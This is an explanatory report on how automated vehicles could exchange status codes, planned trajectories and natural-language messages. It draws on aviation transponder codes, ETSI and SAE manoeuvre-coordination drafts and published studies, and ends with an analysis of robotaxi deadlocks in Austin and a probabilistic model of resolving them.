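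Aircraft transponders use codes of four digits from 0 to 7, which gives 4,096 combinations. Most only identify a flight to air traffic control. Three have the same emergency meaning everywhere: 7500 for unlawful interference such as a hijacking, 7600 for radio failure and 7700 for a general emergency. Controllers and their computers both read these codes.

A controller who receives 7600, the radio-failure code, can predict much of what the aircraft will do next, because a pilot who loses radio contact follows a published procedure for route and altitude. This resembles i-GAME's lane rule, except that here the sender follows the standard behaviour.

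The emergency codes also have a well-known source of false alarms. A pilot who changes 2700 to 7200 one digit at a time may pass through 7700, so the US Federal Aviation Administration advises going through 2200 instead. Controllers ask the pilot to confirm the hijacking code, which is sensible when a person has a minute to check, but a car that receives "emergency stop" from the vehicle ahead may have less than a second.

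Newer aircraft broadcasts include a three-bit field for emergencies. Its eight values cover no emergency, a general emergency, a medical flight, minimum fuel, radio failure, unlawful interference and a downed aircraft, with one value reserved. The list covers only emergencies, while flight plans and controllers handle ordinary intentions.

### An eight-code example

The following table is an illustration, not a published proposal. Each code uses three bits, which allow eight values. A car sends one code at a time with its position and speed. If several codes apply, it sends the one lowest in the table.

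| Bits | Code | Begins when | Ends when | Expires after | What a receiver may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | No status | No other code applies, or the software cannot tell which does | Another code applies | No expiry | Nothing beyond what its sensors show |
| 001 | Driving normally | An ADS is in control and can continue the trip, even if the car is at a red light or in a queue | The ADS hands over control, or another code applies | 3 seconds | An ADS is driving |
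| 010 | Short planned stop | The car stops to pick up or drop off people or goods | Five seconds before it leaves | 3 seconds | The car may stay a while, and doors may open |
| 011 | Yielding | The ADS holds back to let another road user go first | That road user is clear, or the ADS changes its plan | 0.5 seconds | The car is holding back for someone |
| 100 | About to set off | Five seconds before the car leaves a stop coded 010, 101 or 110 | The car reaches 2 metres per second, or cancels its departure | 0.5 seconds | It is a bad time to start passing |
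| 101 | Waiting for help | The car has stopped and its ADS has asked a remote operator how to proceed | Five seconds before it leaves, or when 110 applies | 3 seconds | The wait has no known length, and the car can still move |
| 110 | Unable to move | A fault or damage prevents the car from driving | The car passes a self-test after the fault has cleared | 3 seconds | The car will not drive off without further notice |
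| 111 | Emergency stop | The car brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, or starts to stop because of a fault | The car is stationary, or resumes normal driving | 0.5 seconds | The car's speed is falling or is about to fall |

The receiver treats the sender as having no status once the expiry time has passed since the last message received. Senders would repeat the codes that expire after half a second ten times a second, and the others once a second, so that losing one or two messages does not erase a code. These intervals fit the American broadcast easily. The European CAM falls to one message a second when a car is stationary, so ETSI would have to allow a higher rate when the car's status changes to "about to set off".

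In the earlier example of a robotaxi that stops past a bend, it would send "emergency stop" while braking and "waiting for help" once it had contacted its operator. The car behind could then consider passing, because it would get five seconds' notice before the robotaxi moved.

Five seconds is only just enough for a following car to pass. If each car is 5 metres long, a car that starts from rest 5 metres behind the robotaxi and needs a 5-metre gap before it moves back in has to travel 20 metres. This takes about 4.5 seconds at an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, so a car that had just pulled out when the code changed could finish passing with about half a second to spare. The robotaxi would still have to check its own sensors before moving.

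### When a car sends "yielding" without naming anyone

"Yielding" is the weakest code in the list. Suppose three automated cars meet at a crossroads. Car A is approaching and slows down for a cyclist coming from its left. Car B is waiting on the right, and car C is opposite, about to turn across A's path. A broadcasts "yielding".

If B and C both interpret the code as an invitation to go, they may drive into each other. If only C does, A may set off as soon as the cyclist has passed and meet C in the middle of the junction. In both cases A's code is accurate, because A was holding back for someone, but B or C wrongly assumes that A was holding back for it.

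One remedy, which the table adopts, is to let B and C conclude only that A is holding back for someone. This is safe but not very useful. The message might help C's software explain why A is slowing down, but C must still wait until A's movement shows that the way is clear.

Another option is to add the other party's ID, as i-GAME did. A 32-bit ID lengthens the three-bit code to 35 bits, which rounds up to five bytes. B and C would then know that A did not mean them. But a cyclist without a radio has no ID. Cars also change their temporary IDs to protect privacy, so A could send an ID that the other car had just stopped using. Naming the approach road instead of the road user would avoid both problems, provided that every car numbered the roads at that junction the same way.

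Even an ID does not show that the other car has received the message and intends to go. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026), cars exchange a request, a response and a confirmation, then send status messages while they carry out the manoeuvre. Each of these messages includes both cars' IDs, a manoeuvre number and two time values that keep the cars synchronised. This settles who is yielding to whom, but it requires the cars to negotiate an agreement, of which a single status code is only one part.

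Lights have the same flaw. If two pedestrians on opposite pavements see Ford's moving lights, neither can tell which of them the van has detected. Axios reported that the robotaxi company Zoox was developing sounds that a robotaxi could aim at one person, which would avoid this problem. A radio broadcast has to include the recipient's address in the message instead.

### How little a short payload saves

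Radio packets contain a good deal besides their content, which limits how much a three-bit code can shorten them compared with a full status message. Van de Sluis and colleagues put a CAM packet at 326 to 402 bytes, of which only 14 to 90 bytes are useful data, leaving 312 bytes in both cases. Replacing the useful data with a three-bit code, rounded up to one byte, would give a packet of 313 bytes. The last column assumes a data rate of 6 megabits per second, a common setting for the European Wi-Fi-based radio.

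| Content | Useful data | Whole packet | Transmission time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest CAM | 90 bytes | 402 bytes | 536 microseconds |
| Smallest CAM | 14 bytes | 326 bytes | 435 microseconds |
| Code alone | 1 byte | 313 bytes | 417 microseconds |

The code is 99 per cent smaller than the content of the largest CAM, but its packet is only 22 per cent smaller than that CAM's packet and 4 per cent smaller than the smallest CAM's. i-GAME did not require signatures, and a typical one may add another 64 bytes on the road. The packet would then be 19 and 3 per cent smaller, respectively, and attaching a certificate to the message would reduce the difference further.

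Even these figures overstate the benefit of a short code, because a code without a position is almost useless. A car that receives "unable to move" needs to know which car has stopped and where. In practice the code would go into a message that the car already sends, and one extra byte adds only 0.3 per cent to the smallest CAM. The choice between three bits and eight therefore has practically no effect on radio channel congestion.

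One technical advantage of a short list is that it leaves room for protection against errors. With eight codes in three bits, every pattern is valid, so a single wrong bit turns one code into another. For example, "waiting for help" (101) becomes "emergency stop" (111) if the middle bit flips. Seven bits are enough to give the same eight codes patterns that differ from one another in at least four places. A receiver can then correct any single wrong bit by choosing the nearest valid pattern. In general, correcting *t* errors requires patterns that differ in at least 2*t* + 1 places.

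*Layered construction of Message-Wise Unequal Error Protection Codes* (Lu, Lu and Yamazato, 2026) applies this principle to short commands of unequal importance. It defines six levels of importance and places the patterns for the most important commands furthest apart. Patterns for different levels also stay well apart, so a receiver can identify the level before decoding the command. In simulations with 45-bit patterns, the most important group matched the low error rate of a conventional design while using a signal about 4 decibels weaker, or roughly 40 per cent of the power.

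Lu and colleagues designed their method for slow visible-light links, such as messages flashed from car lamps. They do not say which commands cars should have. Ordinary V2V radio already corrects errors and discards damaged packets, so extra protection for a short list helps much less there.

### The case for few codes

Bandwidth aside, the arguments for a short list concern meaning, testing and adoption. A short list forces its designers to give each code one definition. With eight codes, they can compare all 28 pairs and decide what a car should send when both codes in a pair seem to apply, to avoid overlaps like the DENM's two codes for a burning car.

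A short list is also easier to test. With eight codes, one car can make 56 different changes from one code to another, and two cars can have 64 combinations of codes. A test team can run all of these with each message arriving on time, late and not at all. The twelve event flags in the Basic Safety Message (BSM) allow 4,096 combinations for one car and almost 17 million for two, although many would never occur.

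A maker could exhaustively test how its software reads and sends the codes. It would still have to use the usual method, a sample of simulated and real traffic, to test how the car drives in response, because the right response may depend on the situation. For example, "yielding" means the same thing at a quiet junction and on an icy slope with a bus behind, but may call for different driving.

Fixed entry and exit conditions also make auditing easier. An investigator with a car's log can check whether the car stopped before it sent "unable to move" and whether it gave five seconds' notice before setting off. Software could flag many contradictions between codes and logged behaviour across a fleet. A few of the flagged messages would be correct, such as "unable to move" from a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour on a recovery truck.

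The fourth argument is that a short list is easy to adopt. A maker can add a status field without sharing its planned trajectories or changing how its planner works, and a car that ignores the field is no worse off than before. The teams in the 2016 challenge combined a common protocol with their own controllers, which shows that a fixed protocol is practical. But they also had the full set of measurements, so their success does not show that eight codes would be worth having without those measurements.

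### Objections and replies

A list of eight codes will omit something important. The example list has no code for fire, so a vehicle that receives "unable to move" from a burning car may drive round it when it should keep well away. Supporters can reply that the list need not replace the DENM, which already has a value for a vehicle on fire. The short list would cover the few states that driverless cars encounter often, and the DENM would handle unusual hazards. This works only if the standard also states which message prevails when the two call for different responses. Each car would also need both lists, which weakens the claim that the short one is simple.

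Short definitions also leave room for interpretation. One maker's software might count a pause behind a delivery van as "yielding" and another's as "driving normally". The best solution is to tie each code to conditions that a test can measure, as NHTSA's draft does for the cyan lamp. This is fairly easy for "emergency stop", which has a braking threshold, and much harder for "yielding", which depends on the reason for a car's behaviour. A list should probably omit any code that cannot be tested this way, starting with "yielding" in the eight-code example.

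Stale values are a more serious problem, as the AIS figures suggest. A code that stays in force after the facts change is harmful because the receiver has been given a reason for the stop and may not check further. Automatic updates and short expiry times deal with forgotten values and lost messages, but not with stuck software that keeps sending the wrong code in new messages. The receiver then has to rely on contradictions between the code and the car's movement, and there are few of these when the car is stationary. A following car should therefore treat "unable to move" as a reason to look for a way past, while still watching for the stopped car to move.

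Expiry times also involve a compromise. i-GAME planned to update its flags once a second, while position and speed went out 25 times a second. A car at 40 kilometres per hour travels 11 metres between flag updates. A shorter interval reduces that distance, but if the expiry time is too short, codes switch on and off whenever a few messages fail to arrive.

The last objection is that a list is hard to change once millions of cars use it, because a car sold today may still be on the road in fifteen years with its original radio. i-GAME ran into a small version of this problem before its competition began. Van de Sluis and colleagues decided against modifying the CAM and DENM partly because existing radio units already had working software for them. Designers do find improvements later. *Evaluation of lane-merging approaches for connected vehicles* compared a protocol very similar to the 2016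 one with a modified version in a traffic simulator. The modified version let all the cars finish merging sooner, without a drastic effect on their average speed or the length of the platoon.

The usual reply is to reserve some values from the start. Early editions of the AIS standard reserved value 14, which now identifies search-and-rescue transmitters. The eight-code example has no free values, so adding a code would require a new field. A four-bit field would leave eight values spare and add at most one byte to the packet. Older cars would treat any value they did not recognise as "no status". New codes would therefore be safe to add as long as no one depends on an older car understanding them, but there would still be no safe way to change what an existing code means.

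## Messages that carry more than a code

A code such as "about to set off" does not show where the car will go, but the car can broadcast its planned path. With a few more messages, it can agree on a joint manoeuvre with another car. Some researchers also want cars to exchange sentences, or descriptions of a scene that show why a hazard matters to a particular driver.

### Planned and requested trajectories

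In the preparatory study for its Manoeuvre Coordination Message (MCM), ETSI has each cooperative car regularly broadcast a reference trajectory, the path it currently plans to drive. If a car with priority is in the way of a better path, the car seeking that path also broadcasts it as a requested trajectory. Other cars infer the request from the difference between the two trajectories.

Suppose a car in the right lane of a motorway is catching up with a slow truck. Its reference trajectory stays behind the truck, while its requested trajectory moves into the left lane, where it would come too close to a car approaching from behind. The left-lane car's software detects the conflict, plans a slower trajectory that would avoid it, and calculates how inconvenient the change would be. If the inconvenience is small enough, the left-lane car adopts the slower trajectory and broadcasts it as its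 new reference. The first car then detects that its requested path is free and changes lane, without either car having sent an explicit yes.

If two reference trajectories conflict, the car without priority under the traffic rules has to change its plan, and the car with priority may do so too. If the conflict persists, both cars use a fallback, usually slowing down. Carmakers may disagree about what counts as a conflict. ETSI gives the example of a merging car that accepts a time to collision of less than one second, while the car already on the motorway requires more.

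ETSI also suggests attaching a "cooperation cost" between −1 and 1 to each trajectory. A value of −1 stands for the path a car would drive if all the others gave way, and 1 for the most inconvenient path it would accept to help another car. ETSI prescribes no formula, but a simple linear version would be:

*C* = 2(*c* − *c*best) / (*c*max − *c*best) − 1

Here *c* is the car's internal cost for the trajectory. If the best path costs 20, the least convenient acceptable path costs 60 and the path in question costs 30, then *C* is −0.5. Each maker calculates *c* differently, so two cars may assign different values to the same trajectory, and *C* is only a rough measure of how much a request matters to its sender.

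The preferred form for a trajectory in ETSI's draft is two sets of polynomials based on the lanes, rather than a list of points with times. One set gives the car's distance along the lane as a function of time, and the other gives its sideways distance from the centre of the lane. This form makes a lane change explicit and reduces the effect of errors in heading and sideways position. However, both cars need a map of the lanes, and their maps may differ on where a lane begins. The trajectory therefore ends with an absolute position, so that the receiver can check that it has matched the right lanes.

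Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, simulated coordinated lane changes on a six-lane motorway to measure what planned trajectories add. In some runs, cars assumed that their neighbours would keep their current speed. In others, they used their neighbours' planned trajectories, including those of all vehicles up to 500 metres ahead.

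| Vehicles per km per lane | Prediction based on | Successes per vehicle per hour | Failures per vehicle per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Current speed | 4.1 | 3.1 | 57% |
| 15 | Planned trajectories | 4.4 | 0.7 | 85% |
| 25 | Current speed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 41% |
| 25 | Planned trajectories | 6.2 | 1.6 | 79% |

The success rate rose mainly because cars started fewer manoeuvres that were going to fail. They completed only 7 per cent more lane changes in the lighter traffic and 22 per cent more in the heavier traffic. A failure means that the car ran out of time or gave up the lane change, not that it crashed, so the results are about efficiency more than safety. The results are also probably optimistic, because the simulator calculated the planned trajectories with the same models that moved the vehicles, making the plans more accurate than those of real cars would be.

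### Asking for agreement explicitly

If a car changes its path after a request but sends no reply, the change may be a coincidence. Häfner, Jiru and colleagues argue in *CVIP* that this doubt could make cars very cautious. ETSI's study therefore includes an optional explicit acceptance or refusal.

An earlier lane-change protocol that Häfner and colleagues describe works in four steps:

1. The car that needs to change lane broadcasts a request.
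2. Nearby cars each send it a response.
3. It chooses a suitable partner, which makes room and then sends "lane change prepared".
4. The first car changes lane without sending anything more.

The "prepared" message has the same purpose as i-GAME's "safe to merge" flag. But the protocol covers only lane changes, so every other manoeuvre would need its own set of messages.

Space-time reservation is more general. A car asks to reserve a piece of road, which may be fixed or move with the traffic. Cars that accept send a commitment to keep out of it. The requesting car predicts how all the others will move, assuming they won't cooperate, and enters the space only if it is safe. Cars without a radio fit in easily, because the requesting car treats them like cars that refuse. But a reservation only keeps a space free for one car, so it cannot describe a manoeuvre in which several cars each have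 an active part.

Häfner and colleagues designed their own protocol, CVIP, for such cases. One car sends a request that lists an action for each participant, and the others accept, refuse or propose changes. This repeats until nobody proposes a change. The cars then report the start and end of each action and acknowledge each other's reports. A car can also request information. In their example, a car comes up behind a stationary vehicle and asks how long it will stay there. If the expected stay is below a set threshold, or unknown, the car proposes to overtake while the other vehicle remains stationary. This would suit the robotaxi stopped past a bend, since the robotaxi would commit to staying still while the car behind overtakes.

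In simulations with up to seven actions, no CVIP message exceeded 225 bytes, excluding a signature. The simulated vehicles stood still and accepted every request, so the test covered message exchange but not decision-making or driving.

Häfner and colleagues also argue that explicit negotiation uses the radio channel less than regular broadcasts of trajectories. With *N* cars, *r* rounds of negotiation and *s* actions, CVIP needs *N*(*r* + 2*s*) messages, so ten cars that agree on 20 actions in one round exchange 410 messages. If each car instead broadcast its trajectory five times a second for ten seconds, they would send 500. The comparison depends heavily on the broadcast rate. At one trajectory a second, the cars would send only 100 messages in the same period, although they would have to keep broadcasting when there was nothing to negotiate.

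### From request to cancellation

Recent prototypes combine both methods, with regular broadcasts of trajectories and an explicit negotiation when a car needs help. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, give the timing of such an exchange for a lane change, based on SAE's guidelines:

1. Both cars broadcast their planned trajectories at least once a second.
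2. The car that needs to change lane sends a request every 100 milliseconds. It gives up if there is no acceptance within one second.
3. The other car accepts by sending responses, also every 100 milliseconds. To refuse, it simply sends its next ordinary trajectory message.
4. The requesting car confirms. The other car then brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second and holds its new speed.
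5. The requesting car changes lane once the gap is large enough. If the manoeuvre is not complete within three seconds of its planned finish, both cars abandon it.

The car brakes gently, losing 2 metres per second of speed. After five seconds it is 9 metres, or about two car lengths, behind where it would otherwise have been.

If traffic changes after the cars agree and the lane change no longer offers an advantage, the requesting car sends a cancellation every 100 milliseconds until the other car returns to its ordinary broadcasts. The other car stops making room as soon as it receives the cancellation. In simulations, these messages halved the average time that cars spent on failed or cancelled attempts, which left them free to cooperate with other cars.

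A car can also request cooperation from cars other than the nearest one. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, the requesting car could send its request to any of the four cars behind it in the target lane. The nearest was the partner in 70 to 80 per cent of the simulated manoeuvres, and the next one in almost all the rest. The fourth was never the partner, because a gap that far back could not reach the requesting car within the five seconds the trajectories covered.

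### The European and American standards

ETSI's MCM is still a draft. In the 2024 study's format, a message uses one of two containers. In the first, a car describes its own possible movements as up to 16 trajectories, each covering about the next 30 seconds. The reference trajectory always comes first. Each trajectory has an identification number and a cooperation cost, and a car can accept or decline another car's trajectory by quoting its number. An optional pair of yes-or-no values shows whether automation controls the car's speed, its steering or both. In the second container, a roadside unit or an authorised vehicle advises named vehicles on a path to follow.

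The draft also includes five codes that a sender can use to mark a trajectory: none, emergency, cooperation offer, cooperation decline and cooperation acceptance. These codes are useful because each one refers to a particular trajectory and can specify a particular vehicle, which the "yielding" code in the eight-code example could not do.

SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) is the first edition of the American counterpart, and covers only messages between vehicles. It divides a manoeuvre into parts, and for each part a message gives the vehicle that will carry it out, the vehicles it affects, the timing and the piece of road it needs. The sender can describe the piece of road as a trajectory, or as a box either at a given position or next to one or two named vehicles. Unlike a box at a fixed position, a box defined by two vehicles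 still describes the space between them as they move.

ETSI and SAE plan to align their work, but they use different names for the same roles. ETSI's "subject vehicle" is SAE's "host vehicle", and ETSI's "target vehicle" is SAE's "remote vehicle". Neither standard specifies how a car should choose a partner. ETSI suggests letting cars keep the same temporary ID until they finish a manoeuvre, because changing it partway through may confuse a partner.

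### Tests with real vehicles

*Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu, 2026) describes a demonstration of the draft MCM between a car with a Highway Pilot, a Level 3 system for motorways, and a cooperative vehicle in the next lane. The second vehicle sent an MCM with its intention to cut in. The Highway Pilot slowed the car to open a gap, the two vehicles exchanged further MCMs to coordinate timing and trajectories, and the second vehicle moved across. They also exchanged Cooperative Awareness Messages (CAMs).

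The vehicles successfully negotiated the cut-in in real time on a proving ground. Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu conclude that the system improves safety and traffic flow, and that using standard coordination messages in automated driving is feasible. The demonstration is good evidence of feasibility because it connected the messages to a working driving system instead of a simulated one. It is much weaker evidence about safety and traffic flow, because a test with two cooperative vehicles on a closed track doesn't show how often such a negotiation would prevent a crash, or what happens when a third car moves into the gap.

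Cut-ins are also a fairly easy case, because both cars travel in the same direction and one only has to slow down. *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) reports an experimental test of MCMs at junctions without traffic lights. A priority system governed the manoeuvres, and the messages included the trajectories of vulnerable road users, a group that includes pedestrians and cyclists.

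### The argument for natural language

Cars using any of these formats can communicate only what the designers included. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* that cars should communicate mainly in ordinary language. Some of their premises are stronger than others.

They first describe the drawbacks of the other data cars could share. Raw camera and lidar data take up too much bandwidth. Lists of detected objects are small but leave out context. The internal features of a neural network fall somewhere in between, but cars with different networks can't easily use one another's features. This is a fair account of research on shared perception, but it largely omits trajectory messages, which avoid most of these problems.

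Gao and colleagues next argue that cars should share decisions and reasons as well as perceptions. Two cars at a junction may detect each other perfectly and still not know who intends to go first. The studies of planned trajectories support this premise, but they also show that cars can share a decision without using language. The argument is stronger for reasons and constraints. For example, none of the fields in ETSI's draft would convey their sample message "Cannot brake hard, fragile cargo onboard".

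Another premise is that language is compact. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a car explains in less than 100 bytes that it is slowing down for an unsteady cyclist, whereas the equivalent sensor data would take megabytes. But the useful data in a CAM is about the same size or smaller, so a sentence is compact compared with a camera image but not with a standard message. When the channel is crowded, a car can shorten a long description to "Emergency braking ahead", but a sentence that short does little that a code could not.

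Gao and colleagues also expect language to work across makers, since any car with a suitable vision-language model, which processes images and text together, could interpret a message whatever the car's sensors or software. People such as drivers, remote operators and investigators could read the messages too. This is the most attractive premise, because a new situation would not require a new edition of a standard, but it assumes that different models interpret the same words in the same way.

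The paper supports its case with bandwidth figures, example messages and references to other research, but reports no driving experiment of its own. Hu and colleagues reviewed that research and found that the evidence for language-based driving still comes mainly from simulation and offers no verifiable real-time safety guarantees in open traffic. They see a role for language in making intentions and plans easier to inspect, while other software plans and verifies the driving.

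Gao and colleagues respond to three objections:

- **Ambiguity.** Words such as "nearby" are imprecise. They reply that a message can include numbers, and that a car often needs only a warning. Their example is a pedestrian in front of a black SUV to the receiver's front right. That is enough to make one car slow down, but in a broadcast "your front right" means a different place for each receiver.
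- **Delay.** Large models take time to write and interpret text. They reply that smaller models are getting faster, and that cars which already drive with such models would have little extra to do. The reply doesn't help cars that drive without one.
- **Security.** Anyone who can write a sentence might try to manipulate a car. They suggest copying human habits, such as obeying a police officer but not a child, and leave the method to future research. A digital signature could identify the sender of a sentence, but would not limit what the sentence could ask for.

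They accept that numbers may need to accompany the text, but want language to be the foundation that gives the numbers their meaning.

### Messages about why a hazard matters

Semantic communication is a related idea in which the sender chooses what information to send based on its meaning or its usefulness to the receiver. The message does not have to contain words.

Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications*, apply semantic communication to collective perception. In their example, a car at a crossroads detects six other vehicles, two approaching the junction and four leaving it. The car would usually report all six, but with the semantic method it reports only the two that could affect the cars receiving its message. In simulations of dense traffic on one radio channel, this selection let the channel support up to 4.1 times as many vehicles,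 shortened the time between received messages by up to 67 per cent, and roughly doubled the chance that a vehicle received all the information relevant to it.

Most of these large gains come from omitting information. The simulation divided objects into relevant and irrelevant ones, but on a real road the sender has to estimate how each object might affect another car. If it wrongly omits a cyclist, the receiver cannot detect the omission.

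In *Know What, Know Why*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead add information to the warning. They object that a standard warning makes every nearby driver slow down, even those whose path is clear. On a street in Beijing, they set up a roadside camera that could detect pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles. A computer beside it extracted the important parts of the image and sent them to a car over 5G. The car reconstructed the image of the pedestrian and displayed it over live video of the road, as if the parked vehicle were transparent. The driver could then judge whether the pedestrian was in the car's path.

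The street demonstration showed that the system works. In a traffic simulation, cars travelled faster with it than with standard warnings, but the advantage depended on the position of the roadside unit. It was clearest near the start of an expressway and on the approach to a junction, and small in the middle of the junction, where cars had to give way anyway. The comparison favours the new system because it assumes that cars respond to every standard warning, even one that does not concern them. A European DENM already includes the event's position and the direction of the traffic affected, so a driverless car could ignore many irrelevant warnings without a new kind of message.

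Sun and colleagues trained the sending and receiving software together, and warn that a mismatch between the two would worsen the receiver's interpretation. A car that travels through several cities might meet roadside units with different models. A mismatched model could produce a convincing picture of the wrong thing, whereas an out-of-date list of codes only leaves the car with a number it does not recognise.

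### Reversing to let an ambulance through

This invented example tests what each format can express. Parked cars have narrowed a street to a single lane. A robotaxi has driven 30 metres into it when an ambulance arrives from the other direction and cannot get past. A driverless car from another maker has stopped 5 metres behind the robotaxi. Both cars have to reverse out of the street and clear the junction behind them, starting with the rear car.

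With the eight-code list, the robotaxi would send "yielding". This is accurate, since the robotaxi is holding back for the ambulance, but it does not indicate that the rear car needs to move. A new code for "reversing" would warn the rear car but not show how far the robotaxi needs to go. The designers could attach a standard response to the code, as i-GAME did for its emergency vehicle, so that any car behind a reversing car also backs up if its sensors show that the way is clear. That would work in this street, but in a car park it could make a whole row of cars back up unnecessarily.

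If the messages carried trajectories, the robotaxi would keep its stationary reference trajectory and add a requested one, marked as an emergency, that runs backwards out of the street. The rear car's software would detect that the requested path runs through the car's position, plan a way out and accept the request. The robotaxi would start reversing once the rear car was moving. Covering the 30 metres at 2 metres per second takes 15 seconds, which fits within ETSI's 30-second trajectories but exceeds the eight-second limit in Molina-Masegosa and colleagues' lane changes. A position error of a metre or two could put the planned path through a parked car, so both vehicles would still have to steer by their own sensors.

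The robotaxi could send this message in words: "Ambulance ahead of me. Please back up to the junction so I can reverse out." This gives the request and the reason, and a remote operator could read it too. But "to the junction" is unclear, because the rear car might stop at the junction and leave the robotaxi stuck halfway.

| | Fixed code | Trajectory and reply | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | At most, that the robotaxi is reversing | Path, timing and priority, but little about the reason | Request, reason and unusual details |
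| Delay | One short message | Up to a second to agree, if the lane-change timing applies | Time to write, interpret and answer |
| Ambiguity | Clear about the state, silent about the request | Low if maps and positions are accurate | Depends on the wording and on both models |
| Testability | Testers can try every code | Software can check any path for conflicts, but testers must sample the situations | Testers cannot list every wording |
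| If misread | The rear car stays put and the ambulance waits | The rear car stops in the wrong place or refuses | The rear car may make a different manoeuvre from the one intended |

Delay matters less here than in an emergency stop. A second or two spent on a natural-language message is a small part of a 15-second manoeuvre, provided that the robotaxi waits for an answer. If it reversed immediately, it would cover the 5-metre gap in 2.5 seconds. Ambiguity about where to stop matters more, so the trajectory is the better message. The sentence would be better if the solution depended on something that no message field covers, such as a resident who has just opened a gate and is waving the cars into a driveway.

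The ambulance could also tell the other vehicles what to do. ETSI's study allows authorised emergency vehicles to send instructions, and its example scale of mandatory instructions has a level for emergency intervention. A vehicle could still decline, but would have to justify it. An instruction would settle which car has to give way. But the ambulance's crew and sensors may be unable to detect the car hidden behind the robotaxi, so the ambulance is badly placed to plan the manoeuvre for both cars.

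### Combining codes with richer messages

A hybrid is the obvious solution because each format suits different situations. Codes would cover urgent states, such as an emergency stop, where the receiver has less than a second to react and nothing to negotiate. Trajectories would cover manoeuvres in which cars compete for the same space. Text would add reasons or unusual circumstances when there is time to interpret them. ETSI's draft MCM already combines the first two by attaching its five categories to trajectories.

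Gao and colleagues would instead build a hybrid on language, with structured data as the supplement. The choice matters most for a car that has no language model, or whose model is too slow. That car would miss essential information sent as text, whereas if the information came as a code or a trajectory, it would miss only the explanation. Structured data is therefore the safer foundation, at least until most cars can interpret text reliably and in time.

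A hybrid also needs a rule for contradictions. A car might send the code "unable to move" together with the sentence "I will pull forward to let you pass", because different parts of its software produced them. The simplest rule is to follow the more cautious message, which here means not relying on the stopped car to move. But in the narrow street, if the rear car received one request to reverse and another to stay where it was, this rule would keep it in place and the ambulance would have to wait.

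## Deadlocks between driverless cars

In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed robotaxis from three companies blocking one another on a narrow street. Standoffs like this are the most visible argument for letting driverless cars exchange messages. The strength of that argument depends on what caused the standoffs and whether something simpler than a message would have resolved them.

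### The two standoffs in Austin

The October video shows a street with parked cars along both sides. A white Waymo Jaguar has met a Zoox, a box-shaped robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab is caught in the same blockage. The fullest written account is *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-uploaded article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. It relays a description from the person who filmed the scene, who said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way, and that repeated moves back and forth did not clear the street. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, mentions earlier "duels" between two robotaxis and calls this the first three-way standoff on film. Neither account explains how long the standoff lasted or how it ended.

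An article on 凤凰网 attributes the deadlock to separate algorithms that cannot negotiate priority across brands. This is an inference, since the article cites no vehicle logs and no company. The footage would also fit a Zoox with no room to back up, or a Waymo waiting for advice from a remote operator. The article explains that the scene was new because Austin was the only city where all three companies ran driverless taxis, and Tesla had opened Cybercab rides to the public there on 4 September, less than eight weeks earlier.

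The other standoff involved a Cybercab and two Waymos. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reproduces photographs that the Cybercab's passenger, Chase Dowling, posted on 3 November. They show one Waymo nose to nose with the Cybercab and another close behind it. They don't show how the cars got there, but Dowling wrote that the Waymo in front had turned right at a traffic light "directly into the wrong lane" as the other came up behind.

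If Dowling is right, a driving error started this standoff, and no yielding code would have prevented it. Messages could have helped only once the cars were stuck. The Cybercab had no room to reverse, so either the Waymo in front had to back up or the one behind had to move first. Waymo could have coordinated its two cars without any link to Tesla.

None of the accounts quotes Waymo, Zoox or Tesla, and none of the three companies appears to have said publicly whether its cars could exchange messages with the other companies' cars.

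### Deadlock as a problem of symmetry

Two driverless cars can deadlock when they meet where only one can pass at a time. If both follow the same rule and their situations mirror each other, either both wait, or both start, detect each other and brake. To break the deadlock, the cars need some difference between them or an element of chance.

The simplest model uses chance. In each round, each car independently goes with probability *q* and waits with probability 1 − *q*. The round resolves the deadlock if exactly one car goes. Either car could be the one, so the probability is

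*p* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Because *q*(1 − *q*) equals ¼ − (*q* − ½)², it is largest when *q* is ½, and *p* cannot exceed one half. The cars always need one round, and with probability 1 − *p* they end it back where they started. The expected number of rounds is therefore *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*, so *E* is at least 2.

With three cars, one has to go while the other two wait, so *p* = 3*q*(1 − *q*)². This is highest at *q* = ⅓, where the slope, 3(1 − *q*)(1 − 3*q*), is zero. There *p* is 4/9, and it takes 2.25 rounds on average for the first car to go. The remaining two need another 2 rounds on average to settle their order, for a total of 4.25.

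| Cars | Best *q* | Chance that one car gets out in a round | Expected rounds | Still stuck after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 50% | 2 | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 44% | 2.25 | 5.3% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 42% | 2.37 | 6.5% |

The model makes four assumptions:

- The cars choose at the same moments and independently of one another.
- They all use the same *q* and learn nothing from earlier rounds.
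- A car that goes alone can get clear.
- Cars that start together stop without touching and can try again.

If a round takes five seconds, two cars would need ten seconds on average, but real standoffs last longer. DMNews' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes a clip of two Waymos that kept trying to edge past each other in a street wide enough for one. The uploader called it "10 minutes of amusement". That duration may be loose, but ten minutes is 120 rounds, and cars that tossed fair coins would almost never take that long.

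One possible explanation is that the cars are too cautious. If each car goes with a probability of only 0.05, *p* falls to 0.095 and the average wait rises to about 53 seconds. Another is that the cars' choices are linked, because two copies of the same software with nearly the same view may hesitate and start at nearly the same times. In the extreme case, they always make the same choice.

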